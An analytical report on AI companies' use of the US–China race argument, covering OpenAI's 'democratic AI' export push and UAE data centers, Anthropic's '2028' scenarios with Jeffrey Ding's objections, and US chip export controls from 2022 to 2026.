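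The submission also contained a sales plan, which defined the "total addressable market" as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" market as the countries within it that would prefer to build AI on "democratic rails." The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports, and OpenAI wanted to let more of them into the top tier. To qualify, a country would have to commit to using AI in ways that gave its citizens more freedom, and pose little risk of passing American chips to China. The middle tier would be only for countries with a record of letting chips leak. Under these criteria, an undemocratic monarchy could reach the top tier if it made the commitment and controlled its chip exports.

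OpenAI also cited competition with China to argue for changes in US policy. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI warned that complying with such laws would help Chinese competitors. It asked for federal protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the government. It also argued that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything while American companies lost the protection of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI for copying their work to train its models.

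Altman predicted in the op-ed that authoritarian regimes would keep AI's benefits to themselves, but in the submission eight months later, OpenAI worried that DeepSeek's models were "freely available" and that Beijing would spread them through its foreign infrastructure loans. These claims could both be true, since a government might give away a chatbot to gain influence and still keep a superintelligence to itself.

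In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) introduced "OpenAI for Countries," aiming for ten projects in the first phase. OpenAI would help each partner country build data centers, offer its citizens a customized ChatGPT and set up a fund for local start-ups. In return, the country would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership." Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI needed to expand abroad for its enormous investments to pay off.

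The Trump administration took up the export idea in its AI Action Plan that July. The plan told the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" exports, which bundle chips, models, software and technical standards. It offered these exports to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, whether or not they held elections. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticizes the administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

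In July 2026, The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* described Altman as still asking for more data centers, clearer investment rules and a system that would reach allied countries before an authoritarian one did. It remarked that his commercial diplomacy is "also a fair description of OpenAI's addressable market." Anthropic sees the same threat but would rather withhold chips from China.

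But Altman's idea of who might be authoritarian had broadened. On the podcast *Relentless* in August, he said the fight of the moment was over "AI authoritarianism or liberty," and that it would be "very, very bad" if a single company or government controlled AI, according to News Anyway. In 2024 he had described the danger as coming from foreign regimes and movements, but now it could also come from a company like his own. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that power is safe in American hands, but it is a weaker reason to help OpenAI win.

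OpenAI's conduct partly supports the new version. The company released two open-weight models in August 2025 and, according to News Anyway, signed an industry letter in 2026 asking officials not to restrict such models, although The Next Web had reported that it did not sign a similar letter. But customers can still use its strongest models only through OpenAI and its commercial partners.

### The data centers in Abu Dhabi

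OpenAI's first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies that bans political parties. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the country 18 points out of 100 and calls it "Not Free," as the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'* noted. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* called the program behind the deal "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships."

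The planned computer cluster in Abu Dhabi would draw one gigawatt of power, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to Converge Digest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who leads G42, is the UAE president's brother, the national security adviser and the head of the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. The UAE would also invest in Stargate's American sites.

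The cluster is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that the first gigawatt, running at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centers do now. According to the newspaper, which is based in the UAE, the country's main advantage is that state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. In the United States, a developer can wait years for a grid connection. OpenAI had warned the White House that an authoritarian government's ability to build quickly was one of China's strengths, and the same ability became a reason to build in Abu Dhabi.

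War has since complicated the project. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video. In August, an executive at Khazna, the Emirati company building the campus, said the first 200 megawatts were on schedule, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). A month later, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was quietly revising the larger plan and considering smaller, scattered sites, some of them underground, with air defenses, as reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In late October, it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

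### Three things "democratic" could mean

People might call an AI system democratic because a company built it in a democracy, because voters and their representatives govern it, or because people use it in ways that support democracy. OpenAI tends to shift between these meanings, and the Emirati project fits the first much better than the other two.

OpenAI's models would still come from a democracy if they ran in Abu Dhabi, and this matters because Congress can regulate the company and American courts can hear complaints against it. But where a model comes from is little guide to how it will be used. An authoritarian government can use an American model to protect its rule, just as it can use American rifles.

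Democratic decisions only partly govern OpenAI's AI. An elected American administration supported the Emirati deal, and officials control whether the chips can be exported. But OpenAI's executives and directors decide what its models will do. In May 2025 the company described "global democratic input" as a future step, and in its principles for national security work it concedes that it "is not elected."

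OpenAI's requests to the White House also went against some democratic decisions. It wanted relief from laws that elected state legislators might pass. That is defensible, because Congress is also elected and, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, would have to approve the change. Its request that Washington help "prevent less innovative countries from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms" is harder to defend. OpenAI didn't name the countries, but in the same chapter it complained about copyright rules in the European Union and proposals in Britain, where democracies are deciding how AI companies may operate on their territory.

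The third meaning, use in support of democracy, matters most for the authoritarian-AI argument, and it is the one by which the Emirati partnership looks worst. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control." Yet Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions. One source said the UAE wanted the chatbot to follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*.

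These details come from unnamed people. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published the same day as Albergotti's report, OpenAI replied that it respects local laws but applies certain human rights "red lines" everywhere. The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE and tell users when material broke local rules. That would be better than the silent omissions researchers found in Chinese models.

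Researchers could test the government version by asking it about Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist whom an Emirati court sentenced to ten years in prison over his social media posts. If it refused to answer, or answered only that he had insulted the state, its response would be much like those some Chinese models give about Liu Xiaobo. Even if it answered frankly about Mansoor, a security service could use it for routine office work such as sorting reports about dissidents, which could do more harm than a censored answer.

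OpenAI and Oracle would at least operate the computers, so they might notice such uses and stop them, which a company that only sold chips could not do. But they might not choose to, and OpenAI would find it harder to cut off a partner if it needed that partner's money. In November 2026 OpenAI signed more agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies. Funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

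The best defense of the deal is that the UAE will build data centers anyway. If American companies stayed away, Emirati money might go to Chinese suppliers, and Washington would lose its influence over who used the machines. That may well be right, but it is an argument for American influence, so "American AI" would be a more accurate name than "democratic AI" for what OpenAI is exporting. Anyone who accepts the permanence premise should also worry about the UAE's rulers. Aschenbrenner, one of the strongest advocates of a race, warned in his essay against building the most important American clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships.

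### What companies have asked for in China's name

Other companies lobbied this way before OpenAI. The Transformer article on Silicon Valley and the race draws on a forthcoming paper, written by its author with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, that traces companies' use of the argument since 2018. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors that year, two years after jogging around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over Beijing. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

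The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Wang's Scale AI got one worth $249 million in 2022. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said of Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

The timing suggests a link, but the Pentagon might have bought the software without the warnings. Commercial interest doesn't explain everything either. The chip controls of October 2022 cost American chipmakers sales, and the article traces them largely to officials and researchers who feared that whoever reached AGI first would keep a permanent advantage. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for some of that research, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

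Other companies have used foreign rivals to argue for lighter rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* describes an IBM executive asking senators for "precision regulation," which would cover particular uses of AI but not the technology itself. In an essay against AI safety rules, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that once officials equate leadership in AI with national security, the case against meaningful regulation becomes almost irresistible.

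The companies agree about the threat from China but propose different remedies. Defense contractors want the Pentagon to buy more software, OpenAI wants the world to use more American models, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wants fewer chips to reach China. Each remedy fits the business of the company proposing it, so a legislator can't choose among them based on the threat alone.

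The danger may be real even though OpenAI benefits from warning about it. The evidence on Xinjiang comes largely from leaked police documents, former residents and a human rights organization, and doesn't depend on anything OpenAI has said. OpenAI's claims call for more caution when it is the only source, or when it recommends the policies that would benefit it most. For example, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-controlled." The Party has great power over Chinese companies, but the evidence doesn't show that officials run DeepSeek from day to day.

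Talk of a race can also change what people do. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could raise the risk of conflict. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's ambitions, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. A senator who believes a safety law would let China win the race may vote against it even if no Chinese laboratory is close to winning. OpenAI's campaign against state laws relied on this fear, though that doesn't prove it decided anyone's vote.

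Rendall and colleagues report that Ó hÉigeartaigh later concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He is also one of the researchers who studied the lobbying, so his conclusion and theirs are not independent. A study of American lobbyists can show who spread the story, but not what Chinese leaders want.

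### Countries that belong to neither side

For most governments, the practical question is whether they will have any influence over AI. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an essay for TIME, the computer scientist Vashistha (2026) objects that schools, hospitals and government offices everywhere are starting to use systems that other people designed and tested. He thinks the billions of people outside the United States and China deserve a say in what AI is for, whose needs it serves and how governments regulate it.

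Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) gives his main figures. The United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 percent and everyone else 18 percent. The Carnegie Endowment studied more than 10,000 people with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that three quarters worked for employers in the United States or China. But the United States got about seven times as much new computing capacity as China, so a country without its own data centers is more likely to depend on Washington than on Beijing.

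Some countries have more to bargain with than these figures suggest. An opinion essay in Fortune (2026) mentions Saudi Arabia's energy, India's engineers, and French and Israeli plans for specialized AI. The UAE used its electricity and money to get one of the largest planned data center projects outside America. But that deal gave more influence to the UAE's rulers, not necessarily to its people. Poor countries also have much less to offer.

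A health ministry in Kenya that wants an AI assistant for its clinics could rent an American model, but it would then depend on a company and a government that Kenyans can't vote out. In June 2026, foreign users of two Anthropic models lost access on the US government's orders. If the ministry downloads a Chinese open-weight model, nobody can take it back, but the model may avoid certain political subjects, and the ministry will need computers to run it. An American open-weight model would solve the problem with political subjects but might be less capable. OpenAI would classify both American models as democratic AI and the Chinese one as authoritarian, but a Kenyan official might reasonably care more about which model the ministry could keep using.

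Altman's international body could give such countries a voice, depending on who controlled it. The US government supervised the internet's naming system until 2016, and other governments complained about this for years.

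## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 and Jeffrey Ding's reply

Anthropic, like OpenAI, wants other countries to use American AI, but it puts more effort into keeping advanced chips out of China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for this since 2024. In May 2026 the company set out its full case in *2028*, a paper describing two imagined futures. Two weeks later the political scientist Jeffrey Ding challenged seven of the paper's assumptions. Anthropic and Ding disagree most about how quickly a country can turn a better AI model into military and economic power. Washington has to act at once if that takes weeks, but has much less reason to hurry if it takes decades.

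### From the entente to a coalition

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, is mostly about the good that AI could do. He expected AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty, but saw "no strong reason" to think it would favor democracy, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. So he proposed an "entente," a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition. Amodei called the result he hoped for an "eternal 1991," after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

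Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan went against America's own security interests. Current Affairs later objected that the plan would hand AI to the world's most lethal military.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models at a lower cost, and some people concluded that the American chip controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China could get that many, the world would be bipolar, with such AI in both the United States and China. If it couldn't, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. In a bipolar world, he thought, China might pull ahead even if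 its AI were no better than America's, because it had a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to its military.

In a footnote he added that the goal was to prevent military dominance, and that everyone, including China, should get AI's benefits in science and medicine. Chip controls can't easily separate the two, since a chip that runs a drug-discovery model can also run a military one. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected to the choice between two worlds. Its writer would reluctantly take an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but wrote that those "aren't really the only choices available to us."

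In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei's entente had become a coalition with conditions for membership. Members would share chips, defend one another and deny chips to outsiders. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. He hoped that the whole world would eventually join. A monarchy like the UAE might have to change how it used AI to get in. But Amodei also wants each member to keep full authority over its own affairs, which would make the condition on repression hard to enforce. To justify the urgency, he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, a comparison much like Aschenbrenner's.

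### What Anthropic argued in May 2026

Anthropic published *2028* on May 14, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out. A reply in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that the company had not urged dialogue instead. Anthropic does support talks with Chinese experts about AI safety, but thinks they would go best if the United States were far ahead.

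Anthropic starts by claiming that the political systems where the most advanced AI is created will shape the rules for it, and that these rules will help determine whether AI is safe and whose interests it serves. The internet is a partial counterexample, because Americans built it first but the Chinese government still censored it and wrote its own rules for it. Being first still brings advantages. A country can use a new system before anyone else has one, and it can refuse access to foreigners, as Washington did with two of Anthropic's models.

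Anthropic describes a continuing contest on four fronts: building the most capable models, using AI at home, supplying it to the rest of the world, and staying politically stable while the economy changes. It rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, after which one side has won for good. Yet it also wants to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months and calls 2026 a "breakaway opportunity." These ideas fit together only if a lead tends to grow. Anthropic thinks it does, because a company with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, and because AI increasingly helps to build the next AI. If leads don't grow by themselves, the United States would have to defend this one year after year, and 2026 would be less special.

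| Front | First scenario: a commanding American lead | Second scenario: neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away | Chinese models are only a few months behind |
| Use at home | AI transforms cybersecurity, finance, health care and the life sciences | A state campaign lets China get more out of slightly weaker models |
| Supply to the world | Chinese companies compete only in a narrow group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread, especially in poorer countries |
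| Political stability | No details | No details |

The introduction makes the second future sound worse than the scenario does. In the introduction, Anthropic writes of Chinese companies "even overtaking America" and of large-scale automated repression. In the scenario, Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones. Chinese military hackers get into important infrastructure in most countries, and Beijing gains influence over the markets that use its data centers, but no foreign government uses Chinese AI against its own people. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead, so the gap in the bad future is about the same as it was then. That future is bad because AI would be much more powerful and China would be using it more effectively.

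To get the first future, Anthropic made three requests of American policymakers:

- They should stop chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centers, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment.
- They should punish "distillation attacks," meaning distillation through fake accounts. Congress could make clear that this is illegal, and the government could help American companies share information about it.
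- They should promote exports of American AI.

All three would help Anthropic's business. The company gets nearly all its revenue from AI tools. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Moonshot, one of the Chinese companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Claude Opus 5.5. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, at an expected value of more than $1 trillion, it warned investors that tighter Western regulation could help competitors in less regulated places, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026).

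Anthropic turns away some customers because of its views on China. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that it had barred companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted regions. Anthropic loses sales as a result, but the ban probably also makes Claude harder to distill.

### Ding's objections

In ChinAI, Ding compared the paper to religious dogma that prophesies the end is near. He says that people have been telling him since 2017 that human-level AI is two years away, and that Amodei's date of 2026 or 2027 has become 2028. This criticism is only partly fair, because Anthropic's statement on the February 2025 AI summit in Paris gave the date as "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)," a range that includes 2028. But if the date could be as late as 2030, it is harder to believe that decisions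 made in 2026 will settle the matter.

Ding partly accepts Anthropic's warning about a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, but he is not convinced that such models help hackers more than defenders. One of Anthropic's own examples supports him, since Firefox's developers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But they could do this because Anthropic had chosen to share the model with them. A Chinese intelligence agency that got such a model first would have had good reasons to keep the flaws it found secret.

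Ding's reply on distillation is weaker. He suggests that Anthropic is in a poor position to complain about copying because it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books, and that its broad language about distillation could hurt American developers too. Both points may be right, but neither shows whether Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If that is accurate, the three companies copied on a large scale, but Anthropic would still need evidence of how good their models would have been without distillation to show that they depend on it.

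Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and thinks tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation that Anthropic says it wants. His other three objections concern how fast AI spreads, whether China would be better at using it, and whether there are only two possible futures.

### How long AI takes to spread

Anthropic says that when a new model gets better at finding targets, discovering software flaws or coordinating drones, the government that controls it can deploy it "in weeks, not years." Ding followed the citation to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks there has been a lot of hype about AI in drones. Ukraine is also fighting for its survival, so it will accept failures that a peacetime army would not, and a cheap drone is much easier to change than a warship.

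Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which affect almost every part of an economy. He says his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* documents long delays in more than ten cases. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and it mattered mostly in communications, transport and logistics rather than in spectacular new weapons. Factories show why such changes are slow. Many American factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained much more after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, but this became common only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first public power stations.

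He also disputes the idea that China would be better at using AI. Although Alibaba and other Chinese companies have strong cloud computing businesses, he says, Chinese businesses overall are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud. In a forthcoming paper he finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between military and civilian industry. This is a serious problem for Amodei's claim that China could win from parity. But cloud computing is only a rough guide to AI, and a government can move quickly where it cares most, so China could adopt AI quickly in policing even if its factories adopt it slowly. The police platform in Xinjiang, for example, was in heavy use about 15 months after a state contractor announced its program to predict terrorism.

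Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate an organization's first use of AI from later upgrades. Wiring a factory for electricity took years, but putting in a better light bulb took a minute. Organizations that already use AI seem to upgrade quickly. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, models that anyone can download rose from 13 percent of text traffic in April to more than half in August. An army unit that already hacks foreign networks with AI could probably switch to a better model within weeks, as Anthropic expects, but an army that still plans its supplies on paper could not adopt AI for that work so quickly.

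Even skilled hackers may need help using frontier AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. If the reports are right, one of the world's most skilled hacking organizations was using frontier AI soon after its release but still needed people from the company that made it.

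The best reply to Ding is that AI might do the work needed to adopt it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. A sufficiently capable AI could study how an office works, write the missing software, train the staff and correct mistakes as they arose. If it also sped up AI research, the next version could do all of this better. A reader made a similar objection under Ding's post, praising his book but calling him dismissive of the possibility that AI will improve itself rapidly.

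Ding considers this briefly, citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked and checking the results. He argues that if three specialists had to change this much, a whole economy or army will need a long time to adapt. But the experiment can also support the opposite conclusion, because the engineers adapted within one project rather than over a generation. The experiment doesn't measure how much a more capable model would shorten the process for people who are not AI experts.

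Amodei has given estimates between these extremes. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he was less confident about AI's economic effects than about its inventions, because people and institutions slow things down. He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that, as of October 2026, AI could not yet build its own successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets Anthropic's IPO filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to reach AI that can.

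To settle the dispute, researchers could measure how long organizations take to benefit from AI and whether that time is shrinking. They might follow 20 military supply depots from the day they first get AI agents until they handle more supplies with the same staff, then repeat the study two years later with 20 other depots new to AI agents and a newer model. If the delay fell from three years to three months, and AI suppliers sent fewer engineers to help, Ding's history would no longer be a good guide. If the delay hardly changed even though the models had improved enormously, Anthropic's "weeks" would apply only to hacking and similar work that people already do with AI. Comparing depots or hospitals in China and the United States would also show whether the gap in cloud computing exists in AI too.

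The value of chip controls depends partly on when AI transforms national power. Ding worries that the controls will push China to develop its own high-end chips. Amodei, interviewed by ChinaTalk in early 2025, agreed that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, or between about 2035 and 2040, but called this "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. Those chips will come too late to matter if AI transforms national power before 2030, but if it does so around 2040, the controls may have helped to create a stronger rival by then.

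Slow adoption would also reduce the value of the lead Anthropic wants. An American model 18 months ahead gives the United States little extra power if American hospitals and supply depots need ten years to use it. A country that used ordinary models well could be stronger than the one with the best model. Anthropic accepts a version of this when it warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

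### Two scenarios and other possible futures

Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical, and two extreme cases are a reasonable way to explain a choice. But it is a mistake to treat them as the only possibilities, as Anthropic does when it writes that "either democracies or authoritarian regimes" will shape AI's rules. If the United States, China or neither could lead on each of the four fronts, there are 81 possible combinations. Many are unlikely, because a country with the best models will find it easier to sell them, but that still leaves far more than two.

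The outcome also depends less on policy than the scenarios suggest. Chinese laboratories could stay close by finding more efficient methods, even if Congress tightened the controls. The gap could also widen without any action from Congress, since Anthropic says that China has too few chips of its own and too little capital to compete at the frontier.

Ding adds that the two scenarios assume an all-American AI industry and an all-Chinese one. In practice, companies use models from both countries. Perplexity, an American company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This makes it harder to say which side a hospital or a newspaper would belong to.

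China could plausibly come close to matching American AI without exporting repression. Suppose that in 2028 the best Chinese models are three months behind the American ones. Hospitals in Brazil and Kenya use both, often on their own computers, and Brazilian courts and voters still decide what the Brazilian police may do with AI. China's police use the same models to read private messages and find critics. The party-state would be more repressive at home and more influential abroad, but democracy would not have failed in the countries that bought its technology. Existing dictators might still use Chinese AI to stay in power, and Beijing could more easily pressure a country that relied on a Chinese company's data centers. Those dangers would justify careful rules about what a government buys and who runs it, whether or not the United States had a two-year lead.

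American success might also do little for people in China. If China were 12 to 24 months behind in 2028, it would have models about as good as the American ones of 2026 or 2027, which are easily good enough to sort police reports. In 2024 Amodei suggested that an American lead could help people living under dictators, because democracies could offer them uncensored AI that their governments could neither block nor monitor. A dissident could then have an expert adviser on nonviolent resistance. But Anthropic now bars access to its models from China, so a dissident there would have to break the company's rules as well as her government's, or download an open-weight model.

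Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks which abilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances still matter. Amodei could answer that none of these will matter much once AI is good enough. Bauschard responds that AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else might also be too powerful for the United States to control.

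Some people in China also describe a choice between two futures, but they see Anthropic as the danger. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wrote that society might drift toward either communism, with everyone living much better, or a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies control most resources and the best AI. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI to everyone openly and cheaply. He expects that within a year AI will do his job as well as he does, but he wrote that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race," because if he slowed down, other companies would build the same thing.

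## Whether the race can be won: chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States can hold a lead in AI only if it can keep something essential from its rivals, and American officials have chosen to restrict chips. Methods spread as researchers publish and change jobs, but the best AI chips depend on a few companies in the United States and friendly countries. Nvidia designs them in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. If Chinese factories can't buy the tools to make equally good chips, and Chinese laboratories can't buy the chips abroad, they will have less computing power for training, and their models should be weaker or arrive later.

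The computing power used to train a model depends on how many chips there are, how fast they are, how much of the time they are busy and how long the training lasts. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A training run that needs 20,000 H100s for three months would therefore need about 40,000 Ascend 950s, or more if poor software left them idle. But a laboratory can also smuggle chips, rent them abroad, train more efficiently or copy a competitor's model, and the controls have to deal with all of these.

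### From bans to licenses and back

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment on October 7, 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which it could still sell to China. A year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted the H800 too. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that feed data to an AI processor.

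The Biden administration's last major step, in January 2025, was a licensing system for chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration never enforced it. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which was better than any chip Nvidia could legally sell them before, though by late 2026 it was two generations old. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions set in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for use in the United States, US laboratories had to test the chips, and the government would collect 25 percent.

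Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips to China, and that officials approved nearly 880,000. If all the approved chips had been H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory, they would have equaled Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026. The screening of buyers also looks doubtful. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* relays a New York Times investigation, which found that the listed office of one approved company, New Matrix, was empty and that its owners had ties to a restricted investment firm.

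Most of these chips never reached mainland China, largely because Beijing would not let them in. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

That month the Commerce Department turned to companies that use American chips without importing them. Under a November 16 rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, far below the tens of thousands needed to train a frontier model. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and firms that train models on their behalf. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, unless the recipient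 is an American company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a license.

Congress may go further. On December 3, 2026, three bills cleared the last committee hurdle to being added to the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. They would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, require a way to track exported chips, and tighten limits on chipmaking tools. None was law yet.

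These reversals are a problem for the feasibility premise. A two-year lead is worth little if a president can quickly trade it away, and Washington loosened the controls and tightened them again within 12 months. Rush Doshi, a former Biden official quoted by VOA, thinks the November rule came from a scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over his relationship with a businesswoman whose Singapore company was under investigation for export violations, and he returned to his job 11 days later. Meanwhile, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

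### How much computing power China lacks

The controls have clearly held back Chinese chipmaking. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output amounts to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, or 6 percent at most. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, former State Department official Chris McGuire put Huawei at 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even though he assumed it would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia is improving faster.

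Memory is the tightest limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's factories also lack the most advanced lithography machines, so they can fit only about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC can.

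These estimates compare two companies' production, which is different from comparing two countries' computing power. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and Chinese laboratories already own many American ones. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Google and Amazon make their own chips.

| What is compared | American advantage | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's and Huawei's chip output in 2026 | About 25 to 1 | Other chipmakers, and chips that laboratories already own |
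| New AI computing capacity in each country, 2022 to June 2026 | About 7 to 1 | Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| A study's projection, if Washington tightens the controls | About 11 to 1 | Whether Washington will enforce them |

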